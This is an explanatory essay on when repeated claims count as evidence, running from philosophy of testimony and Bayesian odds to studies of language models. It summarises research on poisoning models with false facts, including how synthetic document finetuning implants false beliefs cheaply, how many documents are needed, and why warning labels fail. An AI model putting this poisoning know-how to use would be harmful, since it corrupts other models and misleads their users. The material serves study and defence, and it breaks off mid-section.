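# Repetition, Evidence and Endorsement in Language Models

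## When does hearing a claim again count as evidence?

A language model is a program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. People use assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, summarise documents and carry out long tasks. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from text that people or other models wrote. The same claim appears repeatedly in that text, sometimes because many people discovered it separately, but often because one person wrote it and others passed it on without anyone checking it.

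Humans have the same difficulty. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This tendency is sometimes reasonable. If five drivers who have never met each report that a bridge is closed, even the fifth report adds some evidence, but if they all got the news from the same post, the four reports after the first add almost none. Whether repetition is evidence depends on why the claim was repeated, and philosophers have worked out the logic of this in some detail.

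### Probable sentences and true sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually came next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps:

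P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given".

After the words "The Great Wall of China is visible from", a model trained on ordinary web text is likely to put a good deal of probability on "space" or "the Moon", because those words have followed so often. The old story that the wall is visible from the Moon is false. A sharp human eye can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is about 110 kilometres at the Moon's distance of roughly 384,000 kilometres. The wall is a few metres wide. A long line is easier to see than a dot, but it would have to be about ten thousand times easier for the wall to be visible.

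The probability of a sentence differs from the probability that the sentence is true. Two paraphrases of a claim have the same chance of being true, yet a model may give one a probability thousands of times lower because hardly anyone words the claim that way. The probabilities of a sentence and its denial also need not add up to 100%, as the chances that a claim is true and that it is false must. Both are tiny, because a writer could have put so many other things in that place. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) cites earlier findings that the logical probability of a statement can differ from the probability a language model gives it.

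A model can still reject the myth when asked about it, even if the myth's wording remains highly predictable, because the training text also contains debunkings and developers train their models further to answer questions well. After "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" a current model may give nearly all its probability to "No". But even the probability of an answer measures truth only to the extent that training has made it do so.

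### Mention, endorsement and verification

The debunkings also matter because they contain the myth. Suppose a magazine writes that schoolbooks used to teach children that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The magazine mentions the claim without vouching for it. A travel brochure that tells its readers the wall is visible from the Moon endorses the claim, meaning that it presents the claim as true. A reader who works out what an eye could resolve at that distance is doing verification, which means checking the claim against evidence that does not derive from the claim's own source. The claim fails this check. Finding the same sentence in a second brochure would not have been a check if the second brochure's writer had copied the first.

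A count of how often a claim appears does not separate endorsements from mere mentions. *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines* defines the spreading of a rumour as repetition from person to person in which nobody takes "epistemic responsibility" for the claim. Thousands of people can therefore repeat a rumour without any of them endorsing it. Such counts are also easy to misread on social media. An account of retweeting listed on PhilArchive treats a retweet as a peculiar sort of quotation and denies that it is an act of endorsement.

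### Where a model meets repetition

A language model's training text can repeat the same claim many times. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, without a record of which pages it came from. When it answers a question, it may no longer be able to distinguish a thousand separate observations from a thousand reprints.

A language model can also encounter a claim repeatedly in its context, the text it processes when it answers. A user may state something in the first message and again in the fifth. The context also includes the model's own earlier replies, which may restate the user's claim.

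Many assistants search the web or a company's files and place the documents they find in the model's context. Five retrieved pages on a product recall may all be rewrites of one press release. But retrieved documents tend to include names, dates and addresses that someone could use to trace their sources.

The remaining route is the memory store, a set of notes saved from one session and supplied to the model in later ones. A session is one conversation or task run, after which the context is cleared. If a model writes down on Monday that a supplier is unreliable, it receives the note on Tuesday without the conversation that led to it. Unless the note includes its source, it can look like a new report rather than a repeat of Monday's remark.

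### The arithmetic of reports

What a report is worth is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. The weight of a report is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication. With H for the claim, ¬H for its falsity and E for the report:

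P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

Start the claim at 10% and let each report be four times likelier if the claim is true.

| What the listener has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One report and two copies of it | 4 to 9 | 31% |

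The last row follows because a copy would have appeared whether the original report was right or wrong. Once the original is known, the copy's likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't change the odds. A listener who counts the copies as separate reports ends up 88% sure. Over a hundred such claims, that listener would expect 88 to be true, but only about 31 would be.

The multiplication in the middle rows relies on a condition, conditional independence. Let A stand for the first person's reporting the claim and B for the second person's reporting it. The condition is that

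P(B | A, H) = P(B | H) and P(B | A, ¬H) = P(B | ¬H).

In words, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that the first person reported it does not change how likely the second person is to report it. Any link between the two reports exists only because both depend on whether the claim is true.

Reliable people's reports are never plainly independent, since hearing one changes how much the listener should expect the other. It would therefore be wrong to require plain independence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two students who each answer correctly five times in six. They must agree at least two thirds of the time because both are usually right. Agreement is suspicious only when the truth does not explain it.

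Language models do not reliably revise their confidence by this rule. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that have since been replaced, so the results are dated. They gave the models questions with a sound supporting passage, a corrupted one, or none, and recorded how confident the models said they were. Sound passages raised confidence, as they should, but corrupted ones did not reliably lower it. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 answered 7.8% correctly without help, at an average stated confidence of 74%. When the researchers supplied reasoning with each sentence replaced by a conflicting one, accuracy fell to 2.3% and confidence rose to 93%. Some of that may be confidence in the wrong answer the passage pointed to, as one would expect of a reader who takes the passage at face value.

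### Experts who follow one another

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman applies this reasoning to people who have to choose between disagreeing experts and may be tempted to side with the larger camp. He asks the reader to imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand followers make the guru's view no more credible than it was when he held it alone. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions and so are right equally often, but that reliability is not enough to make a follower's agreement count as further evidence.

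The proof is short. The likelihood ratio of two concurring reports is the ratio for the first, multiplied by

P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, ¬H).

For a blind follower both terms are 1, since he always agrees with the guru, so the factor has no effect. A follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 80% or 40% of the time also adds no evidence, as long as the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In Barnett's example, a student rolls a die, copies his neighbour's answer on a one to five, and writes down the opposite on a six. He is right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it adds no evidence for someone who has already seen the neighbour's paper.

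The second person's agreement counts as evidence only if the factor is above 1, meaning that this person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness or laboratory does, or may have started from the first person's reasons and checked them carefully for flaws. So a small group of experts can provide stronger evidence than a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

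Goldman reports a suggestion from the philosopher John Pollock that a listener who doesn't know how reports are connected should assume they are independent until there is reason to doubt it. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same field so often take their opinions, directly or indirectly, from some third party. His objection seems right for human experts, and it is hard to see why web pages should be presumed more independent.

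Opinions can be dependent without anyone copying anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people, who may never have met, judging the sex of chicks by the same rule of thumb, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict deserves only 90% confidence, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that they would all agree. If a single person with a different and equally good rule dissents, the chances are even. Barnett counts two opinions as completely dependent if a listener who had heard the first could have been certain of the second before hearing it. By that test, people who share a method can be as dependent as people who repeat the same gossip. The same worry arises for AI models that trained on overlapping text and tend to make the same errors.

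### Repeaters who choose what to repeat

People who repeat a claim seldom do so blindly, and the best reply to Goldman starts from that fact. The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general. Alves and Posselt explain his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*. A newcomer hears the forecast, then learns that sensible locals who know the forecaster's record believe it too. The locals have no view of their own about tomorrow's weather, but they may be good at judging forecasters even if they can't forecast well themselves. Their trust therefore gives the newcomer another reason to believe the forecast.

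The example is persuasive, but it undermines the arithmetic less than it may appear to. The newcomer is unsure whether the forecaster is any good. If the forecast is true, the forecaster is a little more likely to be good, so the locals are a little more likely to follow him. For the newcomer, the crucial factor is therefore above 1, which meets Goldman's own condition. Coady shows that people who defer may look like reflectors and still be discriminating.

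Barnett also argues that when a student judges his neighbour trustworthy and then copies her answer, the judgement is evidence, but the copying adds none for an onlooker who already knows about the judgement. That onlooker would lose nothing if the student fell ill and missed the exam. Similarly, a news site's reprint of an agency's story may show that an editor trusts the agency, but it doesn't show that anyone looked into the story.

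A copyist's agreement is stronger evidence if he actually checks the answers. Another of Barnett's copyists checks each answer he copies from his neighbour and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If he never spoils a right answer, he agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. With him as the second voice in the table above, the odds rise from 4:9 to 8:9, or from 31% to 47%. A fully independent second report would have raised the probability to 64%.

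Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, extends the thought to rumours, which he defends as an important source of justified belief. His main argument, which Dentith (2013) quotes and builds on in *Have You Heard?*, is that people tend not to pass on what strikes them as implausible, so a rumour that has travelled far has passed many small checks. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, objects that how plausible a claim sounds to hearers depends on what they already believe. The blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews murdered Christian children, passed every check in communities that already hated Jews. Each hearer applied the same faulty test, so repetition added no evidence that the claim was true.

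Alexandra grants that the filter works in some places. Research going back to the 1940s found that workplace rumours were mostly accurate and became more so as they spread. The staff had a stake in the truth, several of them held relevant information, and everyone knew which sources were reliable. Without those conditions, the filter can favour false claims. If people pass on false claims twice as readily as true ones, because false ones make better stories, a repetition has a likelihood ratio of one half, and hearing the claim in the table again lowers its probability from 31% to 18%.

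A listener often cannot tell which case he is in because he cannot see the chain of people who passed the claim on. Altay, Claidière and Mercier note in *It happened to a friend of a friend* that people often attribute a rumour to a well-placed source two steps away, such as a friend's father in the police. If each new teller does this, a rumour that has passed through twenty people still sounds as if it has passed through only two.

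### When familiarity is a fair guide

So far the listener has known, or could ask, who said what, but often people have only a sense that a statement is familiar. Psychologists link this sense to fluency, the ease with which a reader processes a text, which increases when the reader has seen the text before. The counterpart in a language model is the high probability it gives to the text's words. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it is often reasonable to rely on fluency when judging whether a statement is true.

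They start from Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)]

P(true) here is the share of true statements among those a person has encountered. Reber and Unkelbach assume that an encounter makes a false statement just as fluent as a true one. The fluency terms then cancel, and P(true | fluent) equals P(true). If more than half of the statements a person encounters are true, a familiar statement is more likely true than false, so trusting it is better than guessing at random.

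In an earlier experiment by Unkelbach, 71 students judged about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of the statements people meet are true, someone who accepts true and false ones alike at that rate will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Accepting every repeated statement would make them right 90% of the time.

Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think that most of what people hear is true, though they admit that direct evidence is lacking. A question such as the height of the Great Pyramid has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the right answer should recur more often than any particular wrong one. Speakers also mostly try to say what they believe, and the encyclopaedias that researchers have checked contain few errors.

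The fluency terms cancel in Reber and Unkelbach's model, so familiarity does not help a person tell true from false among the statements they have met. The chance that a familiar statement is true depends only on the proportion of those statements that are true. The model also treats every repeated statement as equally fluent, whether the person met it twice or fifty times. Their defence therefore gives a reason to rely on familiarity rather than a coin toss, but no reason to grow surer with each repetition, which is how copies do harm.

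In a footnote, they give a reviewer's calculation that helps to show how much evidence a first hearing provides. The calculation assumes that one in a thousand of all the statements anybody could make is true, that a third of the true ones become fluent, and that one in a thousand of the false ones does. A fluent statement then has about a 25% chance of being true. Hearing it raises the probability that it is true about 250-fold, but it is still probably false.

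The condition fails when most claims on a particular topic are false, even if most claims in general are true. Most sentences about China in a reference library may be true, for example, while most lively sentences about what astronauts can see of the Great Wall are false. The condition also fails when someone repeats a claim to make it familiar, since the number of repetitions then depends on their budget rather than on whether the claim is true. Mentioning a claim without asserting it also weakens the condition. We expect speakers to believe what they assert, but a debunking makes the myth's words more familiar even though its writer asserts the opposite.

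People can adjust when they notice that most of the claims they hear are false. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which the easy-to-read statements in a practice round were all false. Participants learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood, and later distrusted repeated statements too, although the practice round had varied only the colour contrast of the print. They could learn this because someone had told them which practice statements were true.

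## Does a claim's frequency in training make a model believe it?

During pretraining, a language model receives text without labels marking which statements are true. It incurs a penalty for each token, which is larger when the model assigned that token a lower probability. Training reduces this penalty, which pushes the model towards predicting whatever the text repeats. Whether this amounts to belief depends on what else the text contains and on how one tests for belief.

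### What the penalty measures

The penalty for a token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was near 100%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Researchers call the average penalty the cross-entropy. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty.

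Suppose that 100 web pages contain the words "The bridge opened in", that 70 of them go on with "1931" and that 30 go on with "1913". Let p be the model's probability for 1931 and, to keep the sum short, let 1913 have all the rest. The total penalty is then

L(p) = −70 ln p − 30 ln(1 − p)

The penalty's slope is −70/p + 30/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.7. So the penalty is lowest when the model gives 1931 a probability of 70%, the same as the year's share of the pages. This result, called frequency matching, holds for any split: if k of n pages continue in a certain way, the penalty is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of k/n.

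Now suppose that the bridge really opened in 1913, and that 69 of the 70 pages copied a misprint from the first. The formula stays the same, because it includes the number of pages but not where they got the year. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.61 per page. A model that had worked out the right year and gave it a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of 3.23, more than five times as much.

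Real training is more complicated than this, partly because the words before the gap differ from page to page. If engineering journals have the right year and tourist brochures the wrong one, a model can learn to give the right year when continuing a journal and the wrong one when continuing a brochure. It then matches the frequencies within each kind of text, and its answer to a user depends on which kind the question resembles and on the later training that teaches it to answer questions.

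A model uses the same parameters to predict millions of different texts, so it learns a pattern that helps in many places more easily than one that helps in a single place. This could make true claims easier to learn than false ones. Correct answers to arithmetic problems all follow from the same few rules, but a model has to memorise careless mistakes one at a time because no rule produces them. A model might therefore be more likely to give correct answers than wrong ones, even when both are equally common in its training data.

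### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this possibility by making right and wrong answers equally frequent. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

In one version, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and an error might change it to 2x + 11. In the other version, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the same problem gives 2x + 5, and every similar problem goes wrong in the same way.

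Krestnikov then measured what share of the probability went to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

The sum covers every wrong solution that his error-making program could have written for the problem, about 12 on average in the random version. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its text would give half the probability to the correct solution and split the other half among the wrong ones. The baseline is therefore 50%, however the model splits that second half.

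Researchers more often test whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a single wrong one. A model can pass that test even if it gives the wrong answers, taken together, as much probability as the correct one. For example, if it is unsure which of five wrong answers will come up, it may give 10% to each and 50% to the correct answer, which is then more probable in every comparison. Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters, the largest in his main experiment, ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs, but by his own measure the correct solution held only 59.0% of the probability.

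That is still nine points above the baseline, so there was some preference for correct answers over random errors. There was no preference for correct answers over those that followed the single false rule. The correct solution's share was 48.8%, which seems to be slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast, with about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against one false rule. In the main experiment's smaller models, the correct answer had no advantage even over random errors, although the measure gives values that are too low at those sizes.

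Krestnikov also made random errors outnumber correct solutions. The figures below are for models with 86 million parameters.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Baseline | Share held by the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The first row is below 59.0% because Krestnikov selected problems less strictly here. The correct solution's probability fell as the number of wrong solutions rose, but it stayed above what frequency alone would give it. At four wrong solutions to one correct, the wrong solutions together held 64% of the probability, but a typical one was less probable than the correct solution. The gap above the baseline grows down the table, though part of that growth disappears when all the solutions compared have the same length. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for the correct solution does not shrink.

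When the errors follow one rule, models favor whichever solution is more common in training. Krestnikov varied the mix of correct and false solutions for his smallest models, which have 3.5 million parameters. The models gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. The result for an equal mix also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and swapped names, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs.

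Predictability appears to matter more than the number of different errors. In another experiment, Krestnikov drew the wrong answers from a table of ten, and one visible digit in the problem determined which one appeared. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. The correct answer still beat the particular wrong answer in the text by about two to one, so this result does not show that the models had adopted the false system. They may only have been less sure of the correct answer.

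Krestnikov can't explain one exception. The truth won, with 55.6%, against a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. He has withdrawn an earlier explanation, that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, because the evidence for it came from comparisons with single wrong answers. He concludes that the training objective contains no built-in "truth compass".

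Reber and Unkelbach argued that right answers recur because a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. Krestnikov's results suggest that this variety among wrong answers gives the right answer a small advantage in a model's training, even when right and wrong answers are equally common. But copying removes the variety. The 70 pages with the misprinted year all contain the same wrong string, so the right year loses this advantage in the case where repetition is the weakest evidence.

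### Retraining a model that already knows the answer

Krestnikov's models began with no knowledge, but developers often update a finished model by continuing its first phase of training on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied the effect of false claims at that stage. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

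The researchers chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible falsehood. For instance, they paired the fact that hockey players hit a puck with the claim that they hit a ball. They put both versions into encyclopaedia entries, news stories, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose, and varied the proportion of texts that contained the false one.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% and 100%, the rate was above 55% for every model size and reached about 64% for the largest. (The abstract gives "over 55%" from 50% upward, but the detailed results show it only from 90%.) Replies that matched neither answer stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the models did not become more hesitant.

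At an even split, the models still gave the correct answer somewhat more often than the false one, probably because they had seen the correct answer many times in their original training. That knowledge protected them only weakly, and Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on concrete, common facts than on specialised or dated ones.

The models' preferences on each fact also tended to stay the same for long stretches and then flip quickly, rather than shift gradually as frequency matching might suggest. When the models trained only on false texts, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A model that has shown no change after a small amount of false text may therefore be close to changing.

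These models read almost nothing except variations on 52 facts, which is far more concentrated than any real update. Training on the false texts also sharply lowered scores on a test of common-sense reasoning, and models that at first gave coherent reasons for their false answers later produced repetitive fragments. Comparable training on true texts caused only a modest drop, so the falsehoods seem to be responsible. Still, it is hard to say how much of the result would carry over to a model that otherwise worked normally.

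Churina and colleagues use "belief" to mean that a model gives one answer more probability than another. This is a weak sense of the word, because a model could pick up a phrase without using it in any other context, just as a person who says "ball" in a quiz might still ask for a puck in a shop.

### Forty thousand documents from one invention

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds such a belief. They used synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a finished model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use the technique to create models with known false beliefs to study.

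The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without them the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture.

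They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time. Some concerned recent events and were easy to believe. Others were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The ones they called egregious contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, when in Newton's law it weakens with the square.

They tested the depth of a belief in three ways:

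- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that never mention it? After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive a challenge? The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
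- **Internal representation.** Do the model's internal numbers treat the claim like a true statement? The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones by those numbers, and then applied them to the implanted claims.

The trained models usually passed the behavioural tests on all but the egregious claims. They used the claims in their work, defended them in debate and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Instructions in a system prompt could also make a model use a false claim, but the model often dropped it under pressure. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests on another model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning switched sides in at most about 10% of cases.

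The probe evidence is more mixed. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained with implanted claims among its examples, could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge. It failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe may pick up traces of the synthetic documents' style, so its ability to distinguish a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it.

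The egregious claims show the limits of repetition. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a passage stating it. All 24 claims had the same number of documents behind them, so frequency in the new text cannot explain why some took hold better than others, but what the model had learned before could. On most of the tests, the probability that the model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question before training on the documents explained about 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold.

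### Quantity, variety and respectable sources

An appendix to the same paper tests parts of the method separately. Training on 500 documents had little effect. Most claims began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and egregious claims needed more. These numbers can't be used to estimate how many web pages would mislead a commercial model, because the false documents made up half of all the text in a short, late phase of training. Web pages making a false claim would be a far smaller fraction of a commercial model's training text.

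Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents about a claim, keeping the total fixed but changing the number of different prompts that generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. The variety of the documents hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents used the claim much more on tasks only indirectly related to it.

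For the more plausible claims, word-for-word repetition did nearly as well as new documents on direct tests. With the same amount of computation, the researchers could replace one pass through 40,000 documents with many passes through a much smaller set without weakening the result. For one egregious claim, however, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered the rate of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%.

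The apparent standing of the sources made almost no difference. The models took up the claim equally well whether the people and institutions vouching for it were real and well known, invented, or unnamed. Replacing technical terms with plain language weakened this uptake somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other helped most.

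All of these documents come from a single source, a description that the researchers made up. Someone who knew that would learn nothing about cakes from the second document or the forty-thousandth. Training has no step that checks whether documents share a source. The consistency that should make a reader suspect copying made the claim easier to implant.

Larger models also showed little sign of resisting the false claims better. Across several families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones took up the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. A variant of the method that used synthetic conversations worked especially well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study. Much stronger models have come out since, and the result may not hold for them.

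### Does a label saying "this is false" survive training?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether marking false documents as false would prevent this. They began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A stronger version also listed the false claims. Both versions weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it identified the warnings and classified the documents as false.

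In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) measured the effect again with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 documents reported that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two more sets described 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented things, with a separate short training run for each. Penman trained the model on plain documents and on documents with emphatic denials at the beginning and end, then counted how often its answers treated the content as false.

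| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Plain documents, with Penman's correction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The model called the claims fictional about 9% of the time on average with labelled documents and 15% with plain ones. The results for the dentist varied a good deal between runs, so the labels had no visible benefit. Penman calls the effect "Negation Neglect", a name from earlier work by Mayne and colleagues. It doesn't happen because models can't understand denials, since they follow the same labels well when the documents are in their context.

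The training penalty helps explain the difference. A label is a few sentences long, while the rest of the document describes Sheeran's training and victory as if they had happened. Each token of that description adds to the penalty if the model gives it a low probability, regardless of the label's content. A model could lower the penalty by learning that such sentences follow denials, or by learning that they are likely in general. Both would fit the labelled documents, and nothing in them penalises a model for later giving a user the false claim that Sheeran won. Penman guesses that the large number of tokens in the document compared with the label may matter.

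This is the same mention problem as in the magazine article about the Great Wall, but here it occurs in training. With the label, the document mentions the claim without endorsing it, yet the model learns nearly the same thing as it does without the label. Ordinary debunkings may do less harm than these documents, because they usually argue against a claim throughout instead of telling the false story in full between two warnings. Neither experiment tested ordinary debunkings.

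Penman's remedy changes the training and leaves the documents unlabelled. After each batch, the software computes a gradient, a list of how much to adjust each parameter and in which direction. Penman built small networks, which he calls Goggles, that add a correction to this list. He trained them in advance on about 4,000 other invented subjects. For each subject, he told a copy of the model that the material was fictional and used its answers as targets. He then adjusted the Goggles until a model trained with them answered in the same way without being told.

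He could then apply the finished Goggles to documents they had never processed. His headline figure is that models trained this way called the claims fictional about 91% of the time. The version in the table averages 88%, and another version, which taught models that the documents came from a safety test, averages 95%. The models still remembered what the documents contained, and their scores on two general tests did not fall.

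A simpler method did at least as well on the two claims where Penman tried it. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers that treat them as fictional. The result was 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist, but someone has to write new questions for every subject. The Goggles avoid that work but require about 190 hours of computing on high-end processors for each model and each kind of label. They have worked only on one 8-billion-parameter model and with a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and they stop working if the later training uses too low a learning rate. Someone also has to identify the false documents beforehand, because the Goggles can only preserve a judgment that has already been made about a claim.

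### When models do learn whom to trust

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) found that a model can learn to take more from a source that has been right before.

The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. In the first stage of training, the text also included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions under one tag, the reliable one, and always conflicted with definitions under the other. For example, if a definition under the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, an answer would describe xyz as a queen.

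In the second stage, the researchers trained the model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which definitions were right. A third of the definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a tag that was new to the model. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. Since the tags were random strings, the difference could only come from the first stage.

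The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It grew with model size, was first noticeable at about a billion parameters, and weakened as the tag became a less reliable sign of accuracy. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under the new tag than with those under the reliable one. They could not explain this result. All of the experiments used artificial data, and the model still absorbed some of the definitions marked with the unreliable tag.

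A side experiment replaced the random tags with "is" and "isn't" and omitted the first stage. The model then linked an alias to a name more strongly after "is" than after "isn't" when asked for the name directly, but not when asked about the person's life. Even a denial inside the sentence therefore had only a partial effect.

What followed the tags helps reconcile these findings. In the first stage, other passages depended on whether a definition was right, so a model could predict them better by using the tag. No other text depended in this way on the labels in Penman's documents or the famous names in those of Slocum and colleagues. Penman's simpler remedy fits this explanation because it adds answers that depend on the documents being fictional. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly, but it suggests that a model can learn to discount a source if its training text shows that source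 being wrong, and that a label alone is much less effective.

Slocum and colleagues found another way to keep a model from believing claims in its training data. They trained the model on conversations with instructions stating that the facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suspect that it had learned the false answers as part of a role. Putting the same instructions at the top of ordinary documents reduced the model's belief in the claims but did not fully prevent it.

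### Taking a claim back out

Many false claims looked sound when developers collected the training text. For example, a scientific paper may be retracted years after a model was trained on it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to remove such claims from two models by unlearning, further training that makes chosen answers less likely.

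Researchers wrote two sets of questions, in different forms, about 141 claims from 91 retracted papers, then trained models to forget the answers to one set. If the models had forgotten the claims, their accuracy should have fallen equally on both sets. With one common method, the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning but only from 85% to 78% on the others, so the training had mainly affected its answers to one form of question.

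Another method did lower accuracy on both sets of questions in a second model, Llama-3-8B, from 85% to 33% on the questions used for unlearning and from 76% to 13% on the rest. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65% to 51%.

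## Does repeating a claim in a conversation make a model rate it truer?

Repeating a claim five times in one conversation changes the model's context but not its parameters. Researchers test the effect of such repetition with a method borrowed from psychology, where experiments on repeated statements go back almost fifty years.

### What repetition does to people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible but obscure statements and asked how confident they were that each was true or false. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). The students rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in every session, and the rest were new each time. Ratings of the repeated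 statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

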